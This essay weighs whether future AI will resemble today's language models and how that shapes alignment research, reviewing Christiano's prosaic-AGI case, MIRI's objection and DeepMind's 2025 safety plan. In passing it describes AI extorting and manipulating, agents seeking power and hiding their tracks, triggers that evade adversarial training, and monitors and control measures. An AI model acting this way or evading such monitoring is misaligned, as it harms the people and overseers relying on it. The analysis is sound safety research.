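# Whether transformative AI will resemble today's language models, and how the answer divides alignment research

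## What it means for future AI to resemble today's language models

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and much of their work is meant for systems more powerful than any they can study now. The obvious stand-in for those systems is the language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict large amounts of text and other data, and then train further to be useful.

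Researchers disagree about how closely transformative AI will resemble today's language models. If the first transformative systems work like today's models, then experiments on today's models are early work on those systems. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for general AI of this sort, built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Other researchers expect transformative AI to work differently. Some of them try to work out the design of these later systems, and some prove results about idealized agents that should hold however an AI is built.

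Safety research relies on certain properties of today's language models. In this dispute, continuity is the degree to which transformative AI shares those properties. Most of them are by-products of how developers build the models.

### How developers build a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Most leading models use the transformer, a 2017 design whose attention mechanism helps the network pick out the most important parts of the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of making a product from such a network into stages, which overlap in practice.

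Pretraining is the stage that takes the most computing power. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. For leading models, pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

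Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they make a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model, with 32 billion weights, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. Shorter runs followed, first on selected math and code and then on long documents. These runs together took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 chips.

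Post-training took about nine more days. The team fine-tuned the model on worked examples, including long traces of reasoning, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a math problem or a program, a checker scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the Olmo 3 models' energy use, reports that generating attempts and computing updates were separate workloads in this stage, and that generation used most of the time and energy. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions.

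A model trained this way writes a chain of thought, its intermediate reasoning in words, before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a transformer needs this text for long reasoning. While the network produces a single token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can get back to the earlier layers only through the token, which the network reads at the next step. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the text, and people can usually follow the text because pretraining left the model with human habits of language. Some relevant reasoning may still not appear there.

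Developers then connect the model to tools such as web search, and to scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan and act over many steps. After release, the model's weights stay fixed until the developer issues an update.

The largest models follow the same outline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, describes pretraining followed by post-training toward the values in a document the company calls a constitution. The term "language model" has become a little imprecise, though. OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra lists more than a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts.

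### The dimensions of continuity

People who speak of a new paradigm usually mean a new learning algorithm or architecture, but the term is used loosely. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chain of thought in 2024. Any future system will share some ancestor with today's models, and people disagree about how far back that ancestor is. According to the post, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the first general AI may belong to deep learning without being a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Interpretability research depends most on the answer, because it splits a network's internal activations into components that an analyst can label, and a network with different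 parts might need different tools.

Whether a future system resembles today's language models also depends on how it acquires its abilities. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people wrote, while reinforcement learning teaches it by trial and error. Korbak and colleagues observe that models used to be shaped almost entirely by data that humans had produced or judged, and that this stops being true once developers reward correct outcomes on a large scale. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that imitation is fortunate because models learn language and an understanding of human values before they form strong drives, so trainers can ask a half-trained model whether training is giving it bad ones. This assumes that the model can observe its own drives and would report them honestly, and the essay establishes neither. One line of safety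 research depends directly on imitation because it shapes a model's character through the documents in its training data. Researchers have found, for instance, that documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) make a model more prone to it.

Pre-release testing is valuable because the model's weights stay fixed after release. Anthropic ran its evaluations of Opus 5 on the final snapshot of the model unless it states otherwise, so the results apply to the released model. A system that kept learning in use would gradually become different from the one the company tested.

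Readable reasoning supports chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated reader flags signs of intended misbehavior. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it applies such monitoring to all internal development and deployment of Astra and similar models. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) would rely on it more, by using it as the basis for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The safety cases it proposes work only if the most advanced AIs "keep looking like LLMs", with reasoning that a monitor can read.

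Future AI could also resemble today's models in the pace at which its abilities grow. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and judges its dangerous capabilities by both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. This kind of threshold research needs abilities to grow smoothly enough for the trend to give warning. How smooth the growth looks depends partly on the measure. Small models score at chance on many math and code benchmarks, so the ability seems to arrive abruptly with scale. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which revealed progress much earlier. A test score can thus jump without a similar jump in the underlying skill. The score may still be what matters for safety, because attack code that is almost correct fails.

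How much computing power future AI needs matters mostly for governance. Bengio and colleagues call pretraining particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute and data, and research on compute governance builds on this by seeking ways to track or limit large training runs. The LessWrong essay adds that the expense of training keeps the number of serious developers small and lets them assign staff to safety. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, already weakens this constraint for developers who copy existing models. If a new algorithm needed only a modest cluster, regulators who monitored only the largest data centers would miss the systems trained with it.

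How motives generalize is the hardest property to observe. Developers reward certain outputs and rely on the network to extend the pattern to situations that the training never covered. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* argues that networks generalize in a fairly well-behaved way, because otherwise deep learning would not work at all. That is good evidence about skill but much weaker evidence about conduct. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn", for example, is a transition in which capabilities generalize to new domains but alignment does not. A reader's reply to the essay also objects that neural networks are unusually opaque and that older rule-based AI would be easier to analyze. The research that depends on how motives generalize uses "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait to study how it spreads and whether auditors can find it. The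 results provide little evidence about a system in which motives form or spread differently.

### How the dimensions come apart

Talk of "the paradigm" tends to treat all these properties as one package. They are only loosely tied.

Olmo 3 is a transformer with largely the same settings as its predecessor, OLMo 2. Yet on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 4.6 percent, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a version of Olmo 3 with three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, scored 80.6. On a test of logic puzzles, the score rose from 13.3 to 80.1, and on PopQA, a test of factual recall, it fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The two base models were much closer, scoring 53.9 and 61.9 on a composite of math benchmarks. The composite is a different test from AIME, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gain came from teaching the model to reason at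 length. Ettinger and colleagues saw improvement at each stage of post-training, so the gain was gradual. Still, someone who tracked only the architecture would have missed it, and an unchanged architecture doesn't rule out a faster gain.

Architecture can also change too gradually for anyone to notice a break. In three of every four layers of Olmo 3, each token can look back only across a window of 4,096 tokens, rather than the whole input as in full attention. Nobody would call that a new paradigm, but such changes can add up. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer, so engineers can fairly easily insert a new type of layer and remove the old ones later. After enough of these changes, it may be unclear whether the model is still a transformer, even though no single release marked the change.

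Astral Codex Ten argues that progress could continue at the same pace even after a real change of method. Companies have little reason to bet on a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If those improvements stop, companies will try existing proposals, and progress will resume from where it stalled at about the same rate. The essay estimates when the next paradigm might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *T* years an even chance of ending within the next *T* years and a one-in-four chance of ending within *T*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally large advance within three years.

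A rule based only on elapsed time is weak evidence. The claim about the rate seems even weaker. Astral Codex Ten also notes that vast computing power would already be available for a new method, which seems as much a reason to expect a burst of progress as a steady rise.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes two changes that could make readable reasoning disappear. One is a change in the rewards used for reinforcement learning, which would leave the architecture unchanged. The other is a move to latent reasoning, which happens in the network's internal activations instead of in written words.

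### Five alternatives to an "LLM AI"

In the debate over whether safety findings transfer to a different kind of system, one useful definition of a large language model (LLM) AI is based on how the system was trained. Developers first pretrain it on large amounts of data about the world, including but not limited to language, and then apply fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The training uses stochastic gradient descent.

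The definition comes with five alternatives, starting with those closest to present models. All five are assumed to be at least as powerful as current LLMs, but not wildly superhuman, and people can train them to do specific things. The descriptions are brief, so the marks in the table are judgments. Any feature that a row doesn't mention can be the same as in today's models.

| System | What it breaks by description | What it may also break |
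|---|---|---|
| A language model that learns in use and gains most of its abilities by updating a memory bank, with its weights left alone | Source of ability; a fixed system after release | Readable reasoning, if the memories are not text; smooth growth; motives |
| A hybrid that owes much of its ability to a symbolic system, one that works with explicit rules and symbols | Architecture; source of ability | Compute needed; smooth growth; motives |
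| An AI that acquires agency, perhaps through reinforcement learning, before it has a comprehensive model of the world | Source of ability | Motives; readable reasoning; smooth growth; compute needed |
| A group of agents far more powerful than any member, as a human society is | Nothing within a single member | Smooth growth; motives; readable messages; a fixed system after release |
| A system that other AIs build with care, for example by adjusting its weights and modules to teach it law | Learning algorithm; source of ability | All the rest |

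The memory-bank system has fixed weights but loses their benefit, because the system in use a year after release is no longer the one that passed the tests. Every agent in the group could be an ordinary language model with a clean evaluation, and the danger would come from what the agents do together. Trends measured on single models would not show that danger.

A break from today's language models can also help alignment, since the explicit steps of a symbolic system may be easier to inspect than a transformer's activations. The agency-first system is more worrying because it acquires drives first and comes to understand people later, if at all. The LessWrong essay counted the opposite order as luck.

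The definition also includes systems to which much current alignment research would not apply. For example, a transformer trained with ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning would count as an LLM AI even if it did all its reasoning in its activations, leaving no chain of thought to monitor.

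## Christiano's 2016 case for studying AI built with known methods

Christiano made his case in November 2016, the year before the transformer appeared, so it doesn't depend on the properties of today's language models. His term "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence built without qualitatively new ideas) is broader than the LLM AI defined above. It would include a system that learned everything by trial and error in a simulated world, if its builders only had to enlarge and adjust learning algorithms they already had, and didn't first have to discover a new principle of reasoning.

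He gave no test for whether an idea is qualitatively new. Most researchers would probably call the transformer an engineering advance, but someone who considers chain of thought a conceptual breakthrough could say today's models already fall outside the category.

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, and his argument did not depend on believing that prosaic AGI was likely.

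### Why building such AI would not show how to align it

Christiano expected superhuman prosaic AI to come from reinforcement learning, which needs a reward that a computer can calculate. Nobody knew how to calculate whether an action served people's wishes. His example was an autonomous company trained by reinforcement learning to maximize profit. It might make cheaper goods than human firms do, but it might also influence government policy, extort and manipulate. Its shareholders would benefit as long as they controlled its hardware and the law could restrain it, but both controls would fail as AI improved.

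Developers could respond by restricting their systems enough to stay in control. But anyone who restricted their systems less would gain an economic advantage, and a few developers who did this might soon overtake everyone else. Christiano thought humanity would probably cope, but the chance of a really bad outcome was unreasonably high.

Christiano argued that a programmer in 2016 could write down a reinforcement learning system that might become superhuman with enough computing power and a lot of tuning, but nobody knew what code to write for alignment, or even which experiments to run first. Prosaic AGI by definition arrives without new ideas about intelligence, so he didn't expect its arrival to show researchers how to align it. He granted that they might work several times more efficiently once they had the finished AI, but thought they would still have no idea how to proceed.

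This inference has a gap. The definition rules out only new ideas about how intelligence works, but alignment may need ideas about other things, such as how a trained network represents what people want. Experiments on a working system could supply those ideas even if building it taught researchers nothing about intelligence in general.

### What it costs not to know the details

Christiano argued that researchers did not need to wait until they knew what the AI would look like, because existing alignment proposals depended only weakly on most of the details developers had yet to settle, such as the architecture and the optimization method. He added that even if every possible design needed a completely different approach to alignment, knowing the design beforehand would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design.

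Researchers who don't know the design can put all their hours into the most likely one. With probability *p* they have guessed right, and each hour is as useful as if they had known the design in advance. If they have guessed wrong, and the designs have no overlap, the hours are wasted. An hour is therefore worth, on average, *p* times what it would be if they knew the design, so knowing it would speed up their work by a factor of 1/*p*. If the most likely design has a probability of 0.4, the speedup is at most 2.5. Any overlap between designs lowers it. If 30 percent of the work on a wrong design remains useful, the average hour is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 of an hour spent knowing the design, and the speedup falls to about 1.7.

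The bound applies only to expected value, and only when work on the most likely design would be worth as much, if that design arrived, as work on any other design would be if that one arrived. It can fail if the most likely design is also the hardest to make progress on. The bound also doesn't limit how long researchers would need to prepare for whichever design arrives. Suppose one design has probability 0.4, twelve others have probability 0.05 each, and each needs a separate year of work. Researchers who know which design will arrive are ready after a year. Researchers who don't know, and who work through the designs from most to least likely, finish the right one after 4.9 years on average and need thirteen years to cover them all.

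The formula also leaves out what researchers learn by running experiments on the real system. Christiano's phrase "several times more efficiently" refers to this benefit. If experiments tripled the value of an hour of research, the combined advantage at *p* = 0.4 would be as much as 7.5.

The bound does little to settle whether a new kind of AI will come first. If prosaic AGI were the most likely route but had a probability of only 10 percent, the formula would allow a tenfold speedup, which gives little reason to start now. Christiano applied the bound to details within the prosaic category, where he thought the critical unknowns were a few large architectural choices.

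### Why a modest probability was enough

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 percent. He saw no convincing argument against it, and he thought that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with enough data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. To show that such guesses are not hopeless, he imagined a forecaster in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way AGI might work. He thought this forecaster could easily have put 10 to 20 percent on the methods Christiano called prosaic in 2016. This is weak evidence, because it is a guess about an imaginary forecaster.

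Christiano's case relied more on timing. If powerful AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on alignment beforehand, so each hour of that work matters more. Christiano guessed that an hour would be perhaps 10 times as valuable if AI came within 15 years as it would be if AI came later. AI that comes soon is also more likely to be prosaic, since there is less time for anyone to have a fundamental new idea.

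The conclusion is sensitive to the multiplier of 10, which Christiano took from a rule of thumb about diminishing returns. Suppose, as an extreme case, that prosaic AGI has a 10 percent chance and would arrive within 15 years, and that every other route would take longer. Prosaic AGI then gets a weight of 0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for all the other routes together, so it accounts for slightly more than half of the value of alignment work. With a multiplier of 3, its share drops to a quarter.

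Christiano wasn't troubled by the possibility that alignment is easy, because researchers should then be able to find at least a candidate solution quickly and move on to something else.

### If a qualitative change comes first

Christiano also argued that the work would be useful even if prosaic AGI were never built, because whatever AI people did build would probably use many of the same techniques, and its builders would face the alignment problems those techniques cause. He thought that having a concrete model to work with was one of the best aids to progress, even for researchers who were sure that at least one qualitative change was still to come.

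Christiano was more cautious in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He said that if prosaic AI turned out not to be the route to transformative AI, his own approach might be totally useless, or it might share subproblems with the solution people need.

In Christiano's approach, iterated amplification, a person works with the current AI to judge tasks that neither could judge alone. Developers train a new AI on the rewards that this assisted overseer gives, then repeat the cycle with the new AI. The training step assumes a learning method that searches through many possible policies (rules for choosing actions) for one that scores well. Christiano could imagine instead using an agent that wanted to make money, with an overseer checking its work at random and paying it accordingly. But he mostly had learning in mind, and he doubted that the eventual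 algorithm would look like anything he could write down at the time.

The problems seem more likely to carry over than the solutions. Anyone who builds an AI more capable than its overseers has to ask how they can judge its work, whether the AI is a trained network or an expert system that follows explicit rules, and Christiano expected the reasoning about the two to overlap a good deal. But a procedure for scoring work is useless if the new system has no training step that uses a score. Of the five alternatives described earlier, the model that learns by updating a memory bank might still have such a step, but a system that other AIs assemble by adjusting its weights directly might not. Christiano's fallback was that learning would probably play some part in powerful AI, even alongside other techniques. That is plausible, but it was a judgment about systems that nobody had built.

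### MIRI's objection

In 2016 some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk longer than most, held that aligning prosaic AGI is probably infeasible. They thought people would most likely have to understand intelligence far more deeply before they could build an aligned AI, and would be in deep trouble if they built AGI first.

Christiano replied that nobody should be confident that the problem can't be solved. That claim covers every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of, much as the claim that a computer system can't be hacked covers every possible attack. He knew of no argument that the problem is unsolvable that came close to being rigorous enough.

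He also replied that if prosaic AI can't be aligned, that would be well worth discovering. If alignment can't catch up quickly once prosaic AGI exists, people will have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. AI researchers probably won't take coordination seriously, or switch to another way of building AI, until they see strong evidence that alignment is intractable. A determined attempt to align prosaic AI is one way to get that evidence.

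In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving alignment on paper in advance. He thought MIRI put the chance low, though above zero. He reasoned that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either impossible or solvable within some decades of effort, and that a few failed attempts are little evidence of which kind a problem is. He conceded that messier problems can take an enormous amount of work, and alignment may well be one of them.

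One technical disagreement concerned adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. A model might misbehave only when its input has a feature that it can easily recognize but that nobody can easily produce, such as a valid digital signature from a particular person. Developers wouldn't find such an input by searching, so they couldn't train the behavior away. Christiano thought developers might get around this by having the attacker show only how the model could conceivably misbehave, without constructing the input. Alternatively, they might use interpretability to see that the model's behavior depends on such a feature. By his account, MIRI's researchers answered that neither idea addressed the essence of the problem. He asked how they knew what the essence was when hardly any candidate solutions had failed yet. Christiano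 admitted that he didn't fully understand their side.

MIRI also tended to think that a solution should ensure that an aligned AI would not later build a misaligned successor. Christiano instead wanted to leave the next generation of AIs in at least as good a position as people are in now, and let them take over the problem from there. He compared this to breeding a docile animal, slightly smarter than a human, that would then help breed the next one.

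MIRI's position has not softened since. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to that position, predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It proposes an aggressive policy response. Christiano had said a similar response would follow if AI built with known methods could not be aligned, but he thought the case for that premise still needed to be made.

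### How the forecast compares with events

Ten years later, the leading AI systems are prosaic by most readings of the term. Neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning all existed in 2016, and developers built today's systems mainly by scaling and refining them. This only mildly supports a forecast as cautious as "more than 10 percent", and it is still unclear whether the same methods will produce superintelligence without a new idea.

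The first broadly capable systems came from pretraining on human text, not from reinforcement learning as Christiano had expected. Reinforcement learning entered later. His reason for expecting it has held up better. He thought that extending other methods to superhuman performance would require new ideas, and developers did turn to reinforcement learning when they wanted models to do more than imitate. Most of Olmo 3's gain in competition math, for example, seems to have come after pretraining. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), Christiano writes that developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. Such training could motivate agents to seek power and hide their tracks, and he thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is more than theoretical.

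Pretraining on text still weakens one part of Christiano's argument, the claim that alignment work depends little on the details. Pretraining was a detail in his sense, since it required no new theory of intelligence. Yet it gave researchers models that understand instructions in plain language and reason in words a monitor can read. Researchers planning in 2016 for agents trained only on reward had little reason to prepare for either ability. Much of the safety research described in the previous section could hardly have started before these models existed, so waiting was probably more useful than the argument implied.

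Some early work remained useful after the change, notably reward learning from human preferences, which Christiano helped to invent. Both kinds of system were prosaic, so this is evidence that a method can still work when the details change. It doesn't show that the same method would still work if AI became qualitatively different.

Christiano's claim that building the AI would not by itself solve alignment has held up better. Developers have had capable models to experiment on for years, and in September he still cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for alarm. Studying AI built with known methods, as he proposed, has become ordinary practice, and Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that the current paradigm will continue.

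### Christiano's later views on language models and superintelligence

Christiano's timelines have shortened a lot. In December 2021 he told Filan, who hosts a podcast on alignment research, that there was a 5 to 10 percent chance that within ten years AI could do most human work much faster. He gave about 25 percent for twenty years and 50 percent for forty. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview from November, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if developers don't slow down. That is a higher probability than his ten-year estimate from 2021, for a harder milestone and in a tenth of the time.

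The main reason is that AI can increasingly do AI research. Once AI can do all of that research, better algorithms immediately yield more and better automated researchers, which then find better algorithms. In his September statement, Christiano estimates that if this feedback is strong enough, six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the transformer. He calls the evidence on its strength very uncertain. Progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science has influenced him most, because designing better algorithms than whole communities of human researchers is a core requirement for such an acceleration.

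Christiano sees more than one way for today's models to lead to superintelligence. Methods tuned on clean, checkable tasks have so far also been useful on messy real ones, so faster progress of the same kind might be enough. A system would also need superhuman learning ability to do well across a broad range of well-defined tasks, and it could then apply that ability to real-world data. He compares this to evolution, which produced excellent chemical engineers without selecting brains for chemistry. But he also thinks it more likely than not that there is a much cleverer way to build AI that no human has thought of. An AI may soon be more likely to find it in a week of work than people were in sixty years.

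If it does, the language model will have been transformative, but the superintelligence will be a different kind of system. Prosaic alignment would then only have to make the AI researchers trustworthy enough to align whatever they design next, a narrower task than Christiano gave it in 2016. In 2019 he similarly hoped to hand the problem to a slightly smarter generation, but the handover could now come within a few years, when few people could check the work. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing flawed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the solution during the acceleration.

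Christiano's estimates have changed within weeks. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three. By November he told Patel that the one-year figure looked more like 10 percent than 1. He says he has underestimated the pace of progress several times and never seriously overestimated it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, reports that many people shortened their timelines in November after METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, published a report on the acceleration of AI research. He thinks some of them shortened them too much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through such an acceleration before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the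 same chance above 50 percent.

In 2016 Christiano treated coordination as something to rely on if researchers discovered that prosaic AI can't be aligned, which nobody had yet done. He now wants domestic and international coordination even without that discovery, and he told Patel that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen.

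## Google DeepMind's 2025 plan and its assumption that the current paradigm continues

In April 2025 Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan for AI built with known methods. It describes how the company intends to prevent harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. The plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build such AI by 2030.

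Christiano argued that AI built with known methods deserved the most attention even if its probability was modest. Shah and colleagues go further and call the current paradigm the most plausible route to highly capable AI in the foreseeable future. They also argue that nobody can plan effective safeguards without a basic model of how developers will build the AI. This is a practical reason to assume some model, but it isn't evidence that the current paradigm will continue.

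### What counts as the current paradigm

In the current paradigm, as Shah and colleagues define it, developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into abilities, and look for algorithms that make the process more efficient. Search means using computation to try out many possible moves or answers. The definition also includes the tools and scaffolding around a model.

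The plan's examples of the current paradigm are large language models and AlphaGo, a 2016 program that became superhuman at the board game Go by combining neural networks with a search through possible moves. AlphaGo first trained on human games, but a 2017 successor learned entirely by playing against itself. A general AI built like that successor would fit the plan's definition even if it had never imitated a person or written out its reasoning.

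In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Filan asked Albanie, a coauthor of the plan who worked mainly on its assumptions, whether abandoning the transformer would violate the assumption that the current paradigm continues. Albanie said it would not. He thought evolutionary algorithms, which can work without gradient descent, would in some sense fit the paradigm too. An uploaded human brain would not fit, and neither would an expert system built without learning or search. He found it hard to think of good examples of systems that wouldn't fit but were closer to current practice.

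The research concentrates on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, and on the abilities they gain through gradient descent. An AI could therefore fit the assumption that the current paradigm continues and still be outside the scope of the research.

### Why the authors expect the paradigm to continue

The assumption would be false if progress stalled before AI became capable of severe harm, or if a new paradigm replaced the current one. Shah and colleagues make six claims to argue against these possibilities. They use the first three in the table to argue against a stall, and all six to argue against a new paradigm.

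| Claim | Main support | The authors' own rating |
|---|---|---|
| More computation, more data and better algorithms have driven progress in AI | Scaling laws; computation for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 | Strong support |
| These inputs can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for five years | A study of the likely bottlenecks up to 2030 | Solid evidence |
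| Further scaling will keep making AI more capable | The record so far | Reasonable support, some uncertainty |
| The current paradigm has a first-mover advantage | Investment in hardware; a trained workforce | None given |
| While it keeps delivering, companies have less reason to fund alternatives | Alternatives are riskier, take longer and could strand existing assets | Likely on balance |
| No mature alternative shows similar promise | The authors know of none | Not decisive |

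The study of bottlenecks came from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch asked whether anything would prevent a training run in 2030 from using 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4. It concluded that enough power, chips and data would probably be available, and that the minimum time a network needs to process its data wouldn't be a barrier either. Scaling this far would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so it also depends on whether each generation of models earns enough to justify the next.

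The claims about alternatives are less well supported. Shah and colleagues concede that rising costs give companies a reason to look for cheaper methods, and that history contains many paradigm shifts. The current paradigm's first-mover advantage consists of chips, data centers and people trained in machine learning. A project to upload human brains could use few of these, but a new learning algorithm that ran on the same chips could probably use nearly all of them. The advantage therefore makes AI less likely to leave the broad paradigm, but it is little evidence that AI will stay close to today's language models.

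The forecast covers only five years, and Albanie expected the team to replan within that time. Filan suggested a rough check using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a change from how long something has gone without one. If the paradigm has lasted twelve years, the rule gives it a 13-in-18 chance, or 72 percent, of lasting another five. If a narrower definition gives it only seven years, the chance falls to 8 in 13, or 62 percent. These figures are no more reliable than those from Lindy's law. Still, a 28 percent chance of a break would be high for a plan that a break would largely invalidate.

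Shah and colleagues expect much of their research to lose relevance if progress stalls, but most of the danger they are planning for would also disappear. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

Astral Codex Ten expects that a stall would send companies looking for alternatives. That search could lead to the paradigm shift for which the plan is least prepared.

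### How the assumptions select the research

If developers build future AI through learning and search, they need a signal that separates good actions from bad ones. People can provide that signal only while they can judge the AI's work, and Shah and colleagues see no principled reason for AI to stop improving at the human level. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) note that even Go experts didn't see how good AlphaGo's Move 37 was when the program played it.

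The main line of research is therefore amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge AI systems. The goal is for people to judge an output as well as they would if they understood all the AI's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. In debate, for example, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If one copy hides a subtle error, the other has an incentive to explain it.

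Even an accurate signal covers only the situations that come up in training. Robust training widens that range by searching for cases where the model fails and training on them. The signal also takes substantial resources to produce, so in the plan a lightweight monitor checks the model's outputs first and passes only the suspicious or unclear ones to more capable monitors. Robust training and monitoring both benefit from models that can estimate their own uncertainty, because developers can then reserve resource-intensive judgments for the cases where they are most useful.

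Shah and colleagues also want safeguards that a developer could put in place at short notice, since powerful AI may arrive soon. This favors methods that fit into current training. They think agent foundations, formal methods and the science of deep learning deserve investment too, but the plan leaves them out because they may take many years to produce results.

Another part of the plan assumes that training has failed and the model is misaligned. The developer treats the model as an untrusted insider, restricts its access to tools and computers, and logs and monitors what it does. Of all the parts of the plan, this one probably depends least on the current paradigm, because a rule about which servers an agent can reach works the same way whether the agent is a transformer or a descendant of AlphaGo.

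The defenses against human misuse depend instead on dangerous capabilities arising in frontier models from centralized developers. Shah and colleagues note that this might not last. If those capabilities came from many easily reproduced components working together, a bad actor could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards.

### The assumption of approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues also assume that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as computation, data and research effort increase, which they call approximate continuity. This assumption lets them prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale and postpone work on the rest. They can tolerate rare surprises confined to narrow skills, as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step.

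Part of the evidence comes from other technologies. Grace and colleagues searched for cases of extremely rapid progress and found several jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but Grace judged the base rate for such a jump in AI to be fairly low. For AI itself, Shah and colleagues cite Owen, who predicted scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues were more accurate, predicting a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point with a twentieth of the model's computation.

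Performance on individual tasks is less regular. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where performance rose from chance to above 90 percent in one step, and the two they describe each involved about ten times as much training computation or more. Some apparent jumps also disappear under a smoother measure, as with the math and code scores discussed earlier. But, as Shah and colleagues point out, researchers may find the smooth measure only after the jump has happened.

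This is decent evidence that general ability doesn't leap when developers enlarge a model. It is weaker evidence that they will notice a dangerous ability in time, because an error of 20 points could hide that a model has crossed a threshold. Many of the studies also vary a model's scale while holding its scaffolding fixed, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolding and post-training might produce larger jumps. For example, whether Olmo 3's large gain in competition math was smooth relative to its inputs depends on how much research effort went into it. Nobody has a good measure of research effort, and a loose enough estimate could make almost any leap count as continuous.

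Later evidence on general capability has been favorable to the assumption that the current paradigm continues. Shah worked with Epoch to combine many benchmarks into one measure going back to 2020. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for a podcast in December 2025, said progress on this measure still looked steady.

Even if capabilities grow smoothly with inputs such as research effort, both could grow enormously within weeks if AI systems take over AI research. Filan objected that people need calendar time to run an experiment, think about the result and build a safeguard. He asked what the company would do if new milestones arrived every three days, and then every day and a half. Albanie agreed that AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work. He said checks would come at shorter and shorter intervals, and progress would have to stop if the team couldn't become confident enough to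 continue.

So if AI progress accelerates quickly, relying on the assumption keeps people safe only if the developer is willing to pause. Shah expects a slower acceleration. He told Wiblin that the first automated AI researchers would be expensive and inefficient, which implies years between the first automation and a full intelligence explosion. Christiano's November forecast for superintelligence leaves much less time.

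### What the plan defers, and whether the reasons still hold

Shah and colleagues postpone work on risks that seem to require abilities that aren't yet on the horizon, because safeguards are easier to design once researchers know how an ability will arise. These risks include AI systems that edit their own weights, goal drift, and the new risks that superintelligence would bring.

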